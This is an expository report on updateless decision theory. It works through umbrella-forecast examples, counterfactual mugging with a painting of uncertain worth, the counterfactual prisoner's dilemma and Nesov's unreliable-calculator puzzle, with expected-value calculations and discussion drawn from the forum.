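# Evidence across branches in updateless decision theory

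## Branches, policies and priors

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a complete plan of action based on its original beliefs, before it observes anything, and then follows the plan for whatever it observes. Wei Dai published the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on ideas under discussion there. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* names Dai and Vladimir Nesov as co-inventors. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole plans back to David Gauthier's 1994 work in philosophy.

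In the more familiar procedure, an agent observes something, revises its beliefs, and picks the action that looks best on the revised beliefs. An updateless agent does not revise its beliefs, but it still takes evidence into account, and in most ordinary problems it behaves the same way as an agent that updates.

The difference appears in problems where the agent still cares about situations that its observation has ruled out. The observation may carry information about those situations, such as the value of a prize offered there. The problem of evidence across branches is how the agent should take that information into account. Writers on UDT have mostly discussed it in passing, in forum posts and comment threads.

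### An umbrella and a forecast

In a common textbook example, someone hears a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, uses this example to introduce diagrams of decision problems and notes that the agent sees only the forecast, not the weather.

A *branch* is one of the ways a decision problem can unfold. For example, if the forecast can be wet or dry, and it can either rain or not, there are four branches. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the branches before it hears the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of rain is 0.3 and that the forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains.

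| Branch | Prior probability | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet forecast, rain | 0.24 | 70 | 0 |
| Wet forecast, no rain | 0.14 | 80 | 100 |
| Dry forecast, rain | 0.06 | 70 | 0 |
| Dry forecast, no rain | 0.56 | 80 | 100 |

The forecast is the agent's *observation*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two forecasts and two actions, there are four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only on a wet forecast, or take it only on a dry one.

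The *ex ante value* of a policy is its expected utility computed with the prior. Write π for the policy, s for a state of the world (everything about a branch that the agent does not control), P(s) for its prior probability, and U(s, π) for the utility the agent ends up with in that state if π is its policy. Then

V(π) = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, π).

The second argument of U is the whole policy, not just the action the agent takes in s. This distinction matters a good deal later, but not in the umbrella example, where how wet the agent gets on a dry-forecast day doesn't depend on what it would have done on a wet-forecast day.

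The ordinary policy of taking the umbrella only on a wet forecast has the highest ex ante value, 0.24 × 70 + 0.14 × 80 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 100 = 84. Always taking it comes to 77, never taking it to 70, and taking it only on a dry forecast to 63.

### Why updating usually finds the best policy

This agreement also holds for other numbers, under four assumptions. The agent decides once in each branch, the state alone determines what it observes, the prior is the same whichever policy it picks, and the payoff in each branch depends only on the state and the action the agent takes in that branch. If o(s) is the observation in state s, the last assumption means that U(s, π) equals u(s, π(o(s))) for some function u of a state and a single action.

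Now group the states by observation:

V(π) = Σₒ [ Σ P(s) · u(s, π(o)), over the states s in which the agent observes o ].

Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, the action π(o) for that observation. Changing the action for a dry forecast doesn't affect the wet-forecast bracket, so the agent can maximise the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately.

It remains to compare a bracket with what an updating agent computes. By the definition of conditional probability, P(s) = P(o) · P(s | o) for every state in which the agent observes o. The bracket for action a is therefore

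P(o) · Σ P(s | o) · u(s, a),

which is the probability of the observation multiplied by the expected utility of a after updating on it. The factor P(o) is the same for every action. As long as it is positive, the action that maximises the bracket is the action that maximises expected utility after updating, and that completes the proof. (An observation with prior probability zero adds nothing to the ex ante value, so the policy may say anything there.)

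In the umbrella case, the wet-forecast bracket is 28 with the umbrella and 14 without. An agent that updates on the wet forecast raises its probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.63 and calculates expected values of about 73.7 with the umbrella and 36.8 without. These are the bracket values divided by 0.38, the probability of a wet forecast. For the dry forecast, the bracket is 49 with the umbrella and 56 without, and the agent leaves the umbrella at home under either method.

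Dai makes the same point in terms of computer programs. If some possible worlds never present the agent with its current input, and nothing in them depends on its output, they add the same amount to the value of every option. The agent can therefore ignore them when it compares options, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

He illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out, and a logarithmic score rewards it for accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give red, before each draw, a probability equal to the fraction of remaining balls that are red. In his sample run, the predictions start at 0.5, then fall to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after a second. These are the Bayesian answers, and the agent reaches them by looking for the function from histories to predictions with the best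 average score. Evidence affects the agent's predictions because this function assigns different predictions to different histories.

The proof above allows one decision per branch, but the urn involves ten in a row. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes when the result extends to several decisions. An agent that faces only chance and its own later moves, and that forgets nothing, can solve the problem by updating and working backwards from the end. If its utility is also a sum of amounts earned at each move, as in the urn, each observation gives a separate problem. This does not carry over to agents that forget. For example, a driver who cannot tell the first junction from the second applies the same policy entry twice in one branch, and it is no longer obvious which action follows from updating.

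### When branches influence each other

Outside those cases, the two methods can give different answers only if there is *influence across branches*, meaning that the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent does, or would do, in another.

Suppose the umbrella owner has a neighbour who knows her habits perfectly. On dry-forecast days he brings her a gift worth 30 units of utility, but only if she would leave her umbrella at home on a wet forecast. Her policy for wet forecasts now affects her utility on dry-forecast days, which have a total probability of 0.62. Leaving the umbrella at home on a wet forecast contributes 14 + 0.62 × 30 = 32.6 to the ex ante value, compared with 28 for taking it. The best policy is now never to take the umbrella, which has an ex ante value of 88.6.

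An agent that updates disagrees with the updateless choice on every wet morning. No gift can come that day, so the agent values taking the umbrella at 73.7 and going without it at 36.8. Influence between branches does not always lead to a disagreement, though. If the gift is worth 20 instead of 30, going without contributes only 26.4, and taking the umbrella is better under both methods.

The neighbour acts on a statement about how she would respond to a forecast she has not heard. Such a statement, called an *observation counterfactual*, can be true or false even if the observation never happens. In this literature's thought experiments, a reliable predictor called Omega takes the neighbour's role. The best known is from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), in which Omega asks for $100 if a coin lands one way and, if it lands the other way, pays $10,000 to those who would have handed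 over the $100.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a harsher case. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has written a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. The virus would also hurt him, so he releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so an agent that reasons from that point pays. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the virus, because the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release it.

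Soares and Fallenstein conclude from cases like these that choosing policies is the better method wherever the two differ. An agent that chooses policies can always adopt the policy of acting as if it had updated, while an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy. This is correct if the methods are judged by their ex ante value. But someone who thinks an agent should judge its options by everything it now knows will reject the prior as the standard once the agent has the forecast, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

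### Shared facts, telling choices and influence

Influence across branches is easy to confuse with two ways one thing can be evidence for another, and all three can occur in the same problem.

An observation can be evidence about a *shared fact*, one that holds in several branches. Suppose the neighbour's gift is a voucher for a local shop, and on a wet morning the umbrella owner reads in the paper that the shop has closed for good. Because the closure had nothing to do with the forecast, the shop would also have been closed, and the voucher worthless, had the forecast been dry. She therefore learns something in one branch about the stakes in another, and this is *evidence across branches*. The forecast itself is not a shared fact, because it differs between the branches.

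News of this kind makes no difference to an ordinary umbrella decision because, by the splitting result, what happens on dry mornings is irrelevant to what she should do on a wet one. The news matters once the neighbour makes what she gets on dry mornings depend on what she does on wet ones. Then she has to ask whether to get soaked for a voucher that she has just learned nobody will honour. Her policy can have separate entries for "wet forecast, shop closed" and "wet forecast, shop open", and the prior has to give joint probabilities for the state of the shop and everything else.

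The choice of a policy can also be evidence about which branch occurs. Someone who notices that she has decided never to carry an umbrella might take this as a sign that she lives somewhere dry. Her only evidence is her own choice, which has no effect on the weather. Including such evidence in the formula would mean replacing P(s) with P(s | π), which can vary with the policy being evaluated. Whether an updateless agent should do this is contested.

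The two standard theories of choice disagree on the same question. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the expected utility conditional on the agent's performing it, so everything the act is a sign of counts. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it takes the way probabilities depend on the option "to be causal rather than merely evidential". In their usual form, both theories apply after the agent has updated on what it sees. Updating is a separate matter from whether signs count, and Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that chooses whole policies. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* places Dai's theory nearer to EDT in how it treats consequences.

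Unlike the other two, influence need not give the agent any information. The neighbour's scheme reveals nothing to her about the weather or the shop. It makes what she gets in one branch depend on what she would do in another, so it enters the formula through U(s, π) and does not change the probabilities.

### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

In Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, an agent that receives an input looks for the best output for that one input, judged by the prior, rather than choosing a full policy. In UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, the agent finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the entry for the input it has received.

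McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two side by side. Let E be a full history of how everything the agent cares about might run, and U(E) its utility. UDT 1.0 picks, for the given input X, the output Y that maximises

Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over the histories E,

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. UDT 1.1 picks the mapping f that maximises

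Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over the same histories,

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm were to implement all of f. Neither formula conditions on the agent's having received X. In UDT 1.0 the input serves only to say which entry of the policy is up for decision.

In a LessWrong example where the difference costs money, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. Saying "$20" whichever way the coin lands yields $20, always saying "$10" yields $10, and the two mixed policies yield nothing, so the agent says "$20".

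A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads has to guess what it would have said on tails. Let q be its probability that the answer on tails is "$10". If it treats that answer as independent of its own, saying "$10" is worth 10q and saying "$20" is worth 20(1 − q), so it says "$10" whenever q is above two thirds. (This report adds the threshold to LessWrong's example.) With the same beliefs, it also says "$10" on tails, so its guess is correct but it gets $10 when it could have had $20. It would choose "$20" and avoid this problem if it expected its two answers to match whatever it said, but the definition of UDT 1.0 doesn't require it to expect that.

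The two versions can choose the same policy even when an action in one branch affects another. In the example of the neighbour's gift, the value of going without an umbrella on a wet forecast doesn't depend on what the agent does on a dry one, so UDT 1.0 finds the best policy by choosing the action for each forecast separately. It can go wrong in the coin game because the best answer on heads depends on the answer on tails.

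## A coin-toss bargain whose prize is of uncertain worth

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent trusts Omega and its predictions completely, but hears about the bargain only after the coin has landed.

The agent has nothing to decide on heads, so there are just two policies. Refusing on tails is worth nothing. As Nesov calculates in *Counterfactual Mugging*, paying on tails has an ex ante value of

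0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

An updateful agent refuses to pay once it sees tails. It then gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 no longer affects its decision, and paying only costs it $100. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT both refuse because, after tails, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one.

If the agent had known about the bargain before the toss, it could have committed itself to accepting. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. He rules this out by having the agent learn of the bargain only after the toss. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, and disagree only about what an agent should do if it hasn't committed.

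The branches influence each other here, since what the agent would do on tails determines what it gets on heads. But there is no evidence across branches, because the agent learns only which branch it is in when it sees tails. It already knows the size of the prize from Omega's terms.

LessWrong lists several variants, including one that replaces the coin with a digit of pi, but none makes the size of the prize uncertain. No published version seems to do so either. The variant below was made for this report, as were the calculations in this section without a named source.

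### A painting that may be a copy

Suppose the prize is a painting instead of cash. It is worth $10,000 if it is genuine and nothing if it is a copy. The agent's prior gives each possibility a probability of one half, independently of the coin. Omega has the same painting whichever way the coin lands, so it is genuine in both branches or in neither.

If the coin lands tails, Omega shows the agent an appraiser's verdict, either "genuine" or "copy", before asking for the $100. The verdict is right with probability q, which is at least one half, whether or not the painting is genuine.

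On heads, Omega must predict what the agent would have done on tails, which may depend on the appraiser's verdict. The problem is therefore incomplete until we specify which verdict Omega uses. Suppose for now that Omega has the appraiser examine the actual painting on heads too, and predicts how the agent would have responded to that verdict. This is the natural reading of "what the agent would have done", because a different coin toss would not have changed the painting or the appraiser.

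If the agent always pays, it loses $100 on tails and gets a painting worth $5,000 on average on heads. The ex ante value is −$50 + $2,500 = $2,450.

If the agent pays on tails only when the verdict is "genuine", its expected cost falls from $50 to $25, because half of all verdicts are "genuine". On heads, it gains only if the painting is genuine and the appraiser recognises it as genuine. This contributes ½ × ½ × q × $10,000, or 2,500q dollars, so the policy is worth 2,500q − 25 dollars in total. That is more than the $2,450 from always paying only if q is above 0.99.

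The threshold is so high because the painting is potentially worth a hundred times what Omega asks for it. To see how this works for other numbers, let W be the worth of the painting, and let a(v) be 1 if the policy is to pay on verdict v and 0 if it is to refuse. On tails, the agent sees v with probability P(v) and loses 100 · a(v). On heads, Omega uses v with the same probability. The painting is then worth E(W | v) on average, which is its expected worth given that verdict, and the agent gets it if a(v) is 1. So

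V = ½ Σᵥ P(v) · a(v) · [E(W | v) − 100].

As with the two forecasts in the umbrella problem, the agent can choose its response to each verdict separately. It should pay if the expected worth of the prize, given the verdict, is more than $100.

If the appraiser says "genuine", the painting's expected worth is $10,000q, so the agent pays. If the appraiser says "copy", the expected worth is $10,000(1 − q). With an appraiser who is right 95% of the time (q = 0.95), this is still $500, so the agent should pay even though the painting is probably a copy.

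An agent that follows this rule uses the ordinary Bayesian estimate of the painting's worth, E(W | v), but still gives heads its prior weight of one half, even though it can see that the coin landed tails. The weights on heads and tails cancel because the coin is fair. If the prior probability of heads were h, the agent should pay when h · E(W | v) is greater than (1 − h) · 100.

At Omega's price of $100, even a perfect appraiser's verdict raises the best ex ante value by only $25, from $2,450 to $2,475. It saves the agent $100 in the quarter of cases where the coin lands tails and the painting is a copy.

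The appraiser's verdict matters more if Omega asks for $6,000. Always paying then loses $500 on average, so without an appraiser the agent should refuse. With an appraiser who is right 90% of the time, the prize's expected worth is $9,000 after "genuine" and $1,000 after "copy". Paying only after "genuine" gains $2,250 − $1,500 = $750 on average, so an agent that hears "genuine" on tails should pay, even though it would receive the prize only on heads.

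In a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that for an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says that the agent decides in advance whether an action should depend on a given piece of information. At a price of $6,000, the past self would want the agent's action to depend on the verdict.

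### When Omega uses a random verdict

Now suppose that on heads, Omega tosses a second coin to pick a verdict instead of consulting the appraiser, and predicts whether the agent would have paid on seeing that verdict. On tails, the agent still sees the appraiser's real verdict, and the price is $100 again.

Paying only on "genuine" still costs $25 on average. But on heads, a genuine painting now has only an even chance of being matched with the verdict "genuine". Heads therefore contributes ½ × ½ × ½ × $10,000 = $1,250, so the policy is worth $1,225.

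| Policy | Omega uses the appraiser's verdict | Omega uses a random verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $2,450 | $2,450 |
| Pay only on "genuine" | 2,500q − 25 | $1,225 |
| Pay only on "copy" | 2,475 − 2,500q | $1,225 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Always paying is now best, however good the appraiser is.

The verdict on tails is as good a guide to the painting as before, so an agent that reads "copy" still has reason to think the painting would have been worthless on heads. But under a policy of refusing on "copy", the agent loses the painting whenever Omega's second coin picks "copy", and in those cases the painting has an even chance of being genuine. The agent would give up a prize worth $5,000 on average to save $100.

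To cover this case, the rule from the previous one must instead use the painting's expected worth on heads, given that Omega uses verdict v in its prediction. When Omega consults the appraiser, this equals the expected worth given that the agent sees v on tails. When Omega picks the verdict at random, the expected worth is $5,000 for both verdicts.

More generally, if the verdict Omega uses on heads is right with probability r, paying only on "genuine" is worth 2,500r − 25, which beats always paying if r is above 0.99. This result does not depend on q, the accuracy of the verdict the agent actually sees.

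This can lead to strange advice. Suppose the appraiser's verdict on tails is perfect, but Omega uses a random verdict on heads. An agent that reads "copy" on tails is then certain that the painting is worthless, but it should still pay. Now suppose instead that the verdict on tails is random and the one Omega uses on heads is perfect. The agent should refuse on "copy", even though it has learned nothing about the painting from the verdict. On heads, Omega uses "copy" only when the painting is a copy, so refusing saves $100 on tails and loses nothing of value. The policy of paying only on "genuine" is worth $2,475.

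A simplified version of updateless reasoning updates on every shared fact and keeps only the coin at its prior probability. It finds the best policy if Omega consults the appraiser. But if Omega uses a random verdict and the appraiser is perfect, an agent that reasons this way refuses on "copy" and gets an ex ante value of $1,225, half that of the best policy.

The agent may not know how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose the appraiser is perfect, and the agent assigns probability m to Omega consulting the appraiser and 1 − m to Omega picking a verdict at random. Then r is m + (1 − m)/2, which is above 0.99 only if m is above 0.98. So at a price of $100, the agent should ignore a perfect verdict unless it is almost sure that Omega uses the same one. This fits Soto's point, in his reply to Yudkowsky, that no rule independent of the agent's beliefs can settle which information its actions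 should depend on.

A puzzle about an unreliable calculator raises a similar difficulty, because the agent has to decide how far the reading it sees applies to a branch where the calculator shows a different one.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Counterfactual mugging always costs the agent money in the branch where it pays. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. LessWrong credits the problem to Chris Leong and a user called cousin_it, who came up with it independently.

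An agent that pays on both heads and tails gets $9,900 either way, and an agent that refuses on both gets nothing. An agent that pays only on heads loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
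| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if neither does. Here, the players are the agent when the coin lands heads and the same agent when it lands tails. If the agent sees heads and treats its answer on tails as already fixed, refusing saves it $100. If it reasons the same way on tails, it refuses in both cases and ends up with nothing.

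The problem shows that an agent can lose money by ignoring the other branch, even if it cares only about the branch it is in. But an updateful agent may pay if it believes that its answers on the two sides of the coin tend to match, because paying is then a sign that it would also have paid on the other side. An updateful evidential agent that doesn't care about the branch that didn't happen will still pay as long as paying raises the probability of the other payment by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100. The argument is therefore strongest against agents that treat the two answers as independent.

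Leong later changed the amounts. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It explains this to the agent, tells it how the coin landed, and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope and, if it had predicted a refusal, does $1 million of damage to the agent.

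One commenter there says he would refuse, because the person whom Omega made the prediction about doesn't exist. Another replies that someone who reasons this way would also have refused if the coin had landed the other way, so Omega predicts the refusal and the damage is real. The way the agent makes decisions causes both the prediction and the decision. This reply seems right, but it relies on the agent giving the same answer however the coin lands, so it gives an updateful agent a reason to pay but not a reason to stop updating.

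### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, decision theorist Abram Demski calls the two kinds of problem all-upside and mixed-upside. In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning gives the agent a better result in the situation where it decides. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes in when it decides. His example of a mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma fits the all-upside description if we compare paying on both sides of the coin with refusing on both.

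Demski argues that the value of paying in a mixed-upside case depends entirely on the prior, and the two coin problems support this. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worthwhile only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying on both sides beats refusing on both by $9,900, whatever the probability of heads.

However, paying on both sides is not always the best policy. If the coin lands heads 99.5% of the time, an agent that refuses on heads and pays on tails has an ex ante value of $9,949.50. It almost always collects $10,000 without paying anything, and loses $100 on the rare tails. So even in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the best policy depends on the prior.

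In the comments, Demski adds that some counterfactual muggings are bad deals. He wouldn't want an agent to give up $10 for $1 million in a world that was always incredibly unlikely. By the formula above, "incredibly unlikely" has to mean a prior probability below about 1 in 100,000. Above that, an updateless agent pays.

The prior also has to cover other predictors the agent might meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. Refusing Omega is worth 10,000p and paying is worth 4,950(1 − p), so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter, using a prize only ten times the payment, gets a threshold of 9/29. According to a further reply, No-mega could be secretly watching even when Omega appears, but a predictor with the opposite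 habit is about as likely, so the two roughly cancel out.

The painting makes counterfactual mugging more sensitive to the prior. The agent now needs probabilities for the coin, the painting and the verdicts, and a view of how Omega predicts. It is still a mixed-upside case, because if the coin lands tails, an agent that pays loses $100 and doesn't receive the painting, whatever the verdict.

### Paying for a branch that didn't happen

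The obvious objection to paying in counterfactual mugging is that the agent knows the coin landed tails, so there is no heads branch in which anyone collects $10,000. The agent can agree that it would have missed out on the money if the coin had landed heads, and still say that this doesn't matter to it now.

Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent can't justify paying on the grounds that it enriches a real counterpart in another world. He also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, which rules out the separate reasons for paying in a repeated mugging.

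The bargain's expected value of $4,950 before the toss does not answer the objection, which is to using the prior at all once the coin has landed.

One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives a better reply by imagining that the coin lands heads. Omega apologises and says it would have handed over $10,000, but it predicted that the agent would have refused to pay on tails. Anyone in that position would wish they were the sort of person who pays. While both outcomes are still possible, the agent should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, so the two outcomes are no longer equally likely and paying now doesn't raise the chance of getting anything.

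A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent offered the chance today to turn itself into one that will pay tomorrow should accept. A theory that rules out paying therefore implies that the agent should switch to a different theory. On this view, there is little point in studying such a theory, because an AI that could modify itself wouldn't keep it for long.

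Defenders of updating can answer with *sophisticated choice*, a standard approach in philosophy in which the agent predicts what it will do later and makes only plans that it will carry out. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that such an agent refuses to pay without being inconsistent, because it never planned to pay. Dai responds that the agent would still switch to a theory under which it pays if it could do so before learning how the coin landed.

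Before any bargain begins, Dai's point is a good reason to adopt a policy of paying, or to build that policy into an agent that might face such a bargain. It is a weaker reason to pay for an agent that never had that opportunity and already knows the coin landed tails. Such an agent can agree that it would have been better to be the kind of agent that pays, and still keep its $100. The argument from self-modification doesn't show that the agent should judge its choice by the prior, which it would need to do to persuade the agent to pay.

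Another reason some people may want to pay is that they care about what would have happened if this coin had landed the other way. The painting separates this motive from the policy argument. Suppose the appraiser is perfect, Omega uses a random verdict on heads, and the agent sees tails and a verdict of "copy". The same painting would still have been worthless if the coin had landed heads, so someone who cares only about how this toss might have turned out has no reason to pay.

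By the policy argument, the agent should still pay. Before the toss and the appraisal, it would sign a contract to pay on either verdict, because paying on either verdict is worth $2,450, while paying only on "genuine" is worth $1,225. So an agent that pays on tails because it would have agreed to do so in advance must also be willing to pay $100 for a painting it knows is worthless whichever way the coin lands.

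## What an unreliable calculator's reading says about the branch where it read differently

In the painting variant of counterfactual mugging, the best policy depended on how the verdict Omega used on heads related to the one the agent heard on tails. Nesov raised a similar difficulty in 2011 with Counterfactual Calculation, a thought experiment on LessWrong in which two branches contain opposite readings of the same mathematical fact.

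The agent is taking a test that asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula whose value is a whole number but which is too complicated for the agent to evaluate. The agent has no reason to expect one answer over the other, so it gives each a probability of one half. It has a calculator that displays whether a formula's value is even or odd. The calculator is right 99% of the time, and its errors are random, so typing in the same formula on the same occasion could have produced the other reading.

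The calculator shows "even", and the agent writes "even" on its test sheet. Then Omega appears and asks the agent what final answer to write on the test sheet in the situation where the calculator showed "odd" instead. Omega will write the agent's answer there, and whatever the agent's counterpart in that situation would have written doesn't count.

### The intuitive answer and the updateless answer

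The intuitive answer is "even". A faulty calculator can't change a number's parity, so Q is even in both situations or odd in both. The agent is 99% sure that Q is even. If it is, the calculator was wrong in the situation where it showed "odd", and the agent can use what it knows to correct the sheet. One commenter makes this argument and asks what he is missing.

The updateless answer is "odd". We can see why by listing the four kinds of world with their prior probabilities and marking the test sheet in each under the two possible instructions. Under either instruction, the agent writes "even" on its own sheet when it sees "even".

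| Parity of Q | Display | Prior probability | Sheet if the instruction is "even" | Sheet if the instruction is "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 | Right | Right |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 | Right | Wrong |
| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 | Wrong | Right |
| Odd | "even" | 0.005 | Wrong | Wrong |

The sheet is right with probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 if the instruction is "even", and 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99 if it is "odd".

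The instruction is what the policy prescribes after the agent sees "even". The agent can't tell a correct "even" from a mistaken one, so it gives the same instruction in both cases. Omega carries out that instruction in all the worlds where the calculator displays "odd", and Q is odd in 99% of those worlds, weighted by prior probability. An agent that has "even" written there ends up with "even" on every sheet, whatever the calculator shows, and so gains nothing from using it.

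If Omega asked, before the agent typed anything in, what to write in the case where the display reads "odd", the sensible reply would be to write "odd". Omega is actually asking for the same entry on the same sheets, and the only difference is that the agent has now seen "even".

The updateless agent doesn't ignore the calculator. The part of the ex ante value that depends on the instruction is

P(display "odd") · P(the instruction is correct | display "odd"),

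so the agent does use an ordinary conditional probability. But the reading it conditions on is the one in the worlds where Omega writes, and the agent has seen a different one. As with the painting, this means doing something that looks pointless from where the agent stands. It is 99% sure that Q is even, and it tells Omega to write "odd".

### Which worlds Omega writes in

Several commenters complained that the puzzle was underspecified. One asked at what point the situation Omega describes departs from the actual one. If Omega only changes the display, he wrote, the agent should say "even", but if Omega repairs an error inside the calculator, the agent should say "odd". Both answers are correct. In the repair case the actual calculator must have been wrong, so Q is odd. Another commenter argued that the agent can't use the 99% figure without knowing how Omega selected the situation it is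 asking about.

Nesov replied that Omega changes the test sheet in all possible worlds where the calculator shows "odd", and he added this to the puzzle. He uses "counterfactual" to mean an event, which is a set of possible worlds that fit a description. A description such as "the calculator showed 'odd'" is too general to pick out one world.

With that clarification, the table above is the right one and "odd" is the best instruction. A small change to the protocol reverses the result. Suppose Omega draws one world according to the prior and finds the agent looking at "even". It makes a copy of that world, identical except that the display now reads "odd", and asks the agent what to write on the copy's sheet. It then scores that sheet. (This version and its figures are additions to Nesov's puzzle.)

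Every copy comes from a world where the calculator displayed "even". Those worlds have a total probability of 0.5, and the ones where Q is even have a probability of 0.495, so the instruction "even" is right 99% of the time. An agent that had to choose its instruction before using the calculator would also choose "even", so this is the updateless answer to the new problem. The display in the copy carries no information about Q, because Omega set it to "odd" regardless of Q's parity.

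The intuitive argument fits this second protocol because it treats the other situation as a single sheet attached to the agent's own world, with the same Q and a different display. Nesov's Omega writes on many more sheets, and if the display can be trusted, most of them are in worlds where Q is odd.

It also matters whose answer Omega uses. Suppose Omega copies every world, reverses the display in the copy, and lets the agent in the copy fill in its own sheet without knowing that it is in a copy. Originals and copies count equally. An agent that sees "odd" might be in an original world, where Q is probably odd, or in a copy of a world that displayed "even", where Q is probably even. These possibilities are equally likely, so no policy gets more than half of all the sheets right. If Omega instead uses the answer of the agent that saw the unaltered reading, 99% of the sheets can be right in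 both the originals and the copies. The worlds and displays are the same in both versions, but in the second, Omega consults the policy on an input that is still evidence about Q.

Suppose an agent is unsure which protocol Omega follows. It assigns probability m to Omega altering a copy of the agent's own world, and 1 − m to Omega writing in every world displaying "odd". The instruction "even" is right with probability 0.99m + 0.01(1 − m), which is above one half whenever m is above one half. In the painting case, the agent had to be almost certain of the protocol before acting on a verdict of "copy", because the prize was worth so much more than the payment. Here the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so the agent only needs to judge which protocol is more likely.

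### When Omega visits a world at random

The longest exchange in the thread was about a calculation one commenter called U_replace. He thought it made no difference what the agent told Omega.

His reasoning is easiest to follow with a hundred worlds that all share the same Q. The calculator is right in 99 of them and wrong in one. Omega visits one world at random, asks the agent there for an instruction, and applies it to the sheet in every world with the opposite reading. If the agent tells Omega to write what the agent's calculator shows, all hundred sheets end up with the same answer. There is a 99% chance that they are all right and a 1% chance that they are all wrong, so on average 99 are right. If the agent tells Omega to write the opposite of what the agent's calculator shows, each sheet matches the calculator in its own world, and exactly 99 are right.

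The commenter compared this to an urn with 99 white balls and one black one. A player who wants white balls can draw a ball at random and change all the others to its colour. The expected number of white balls is 99 whether or not the player does this.

Nesov computed a value of 50 for the policy that the commenter had valued at 99. By the terms of the puzzle, he pointed out, Omega appears where the calculator shows "even". Another commenter, who analysed the puzzle with UDT 1.1, got the same 50 from a model with a hundred worlds. If Q is even, Omega visits a world where the calculator is right. If Q is odd, the only world displaying "even" is the one with the faulty reading, so Omega visits that one. Since Q is as likely to be odd as even, writing the visited world's reading everywhere gives

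0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

right answers on average, compared with 99 from letting each sheet match its own display.

The two sides disagree about p, the prior probability that the calculator is right in the world Omega visits. Writing that world's reading on every sheet yields an average of 100p right answers per 100 sheets, while leaving each sheet to its own calculator yields 99. If Omega visits at random, p is 0.99 and the two policies do equally well. If Omega goes only where the display is "even", p is 0.5 and the first policy averages only 50. Each calculation is correct for its own protocol, but Nesov's description of the puzzle supports the second protocol.

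The commenter also defended the tie from the point of view of an agent that has seen "even". The agent is 99% sure that Q is even, in which case its instruction affects the 1% of worlds where the calculator is wrong. If Q is odd, which has a 1% chance, the instruction affects 99% of worlds. The expected gains from "even" (0.99 × 0.01) and "odd" (0.01 × 0.99) are therefore equal. Another commenter accepted this arithmetic but broke the tie out of caution, because he would rather be wrong in a few worlds for certain than run a small risk of being wrong in all of them.

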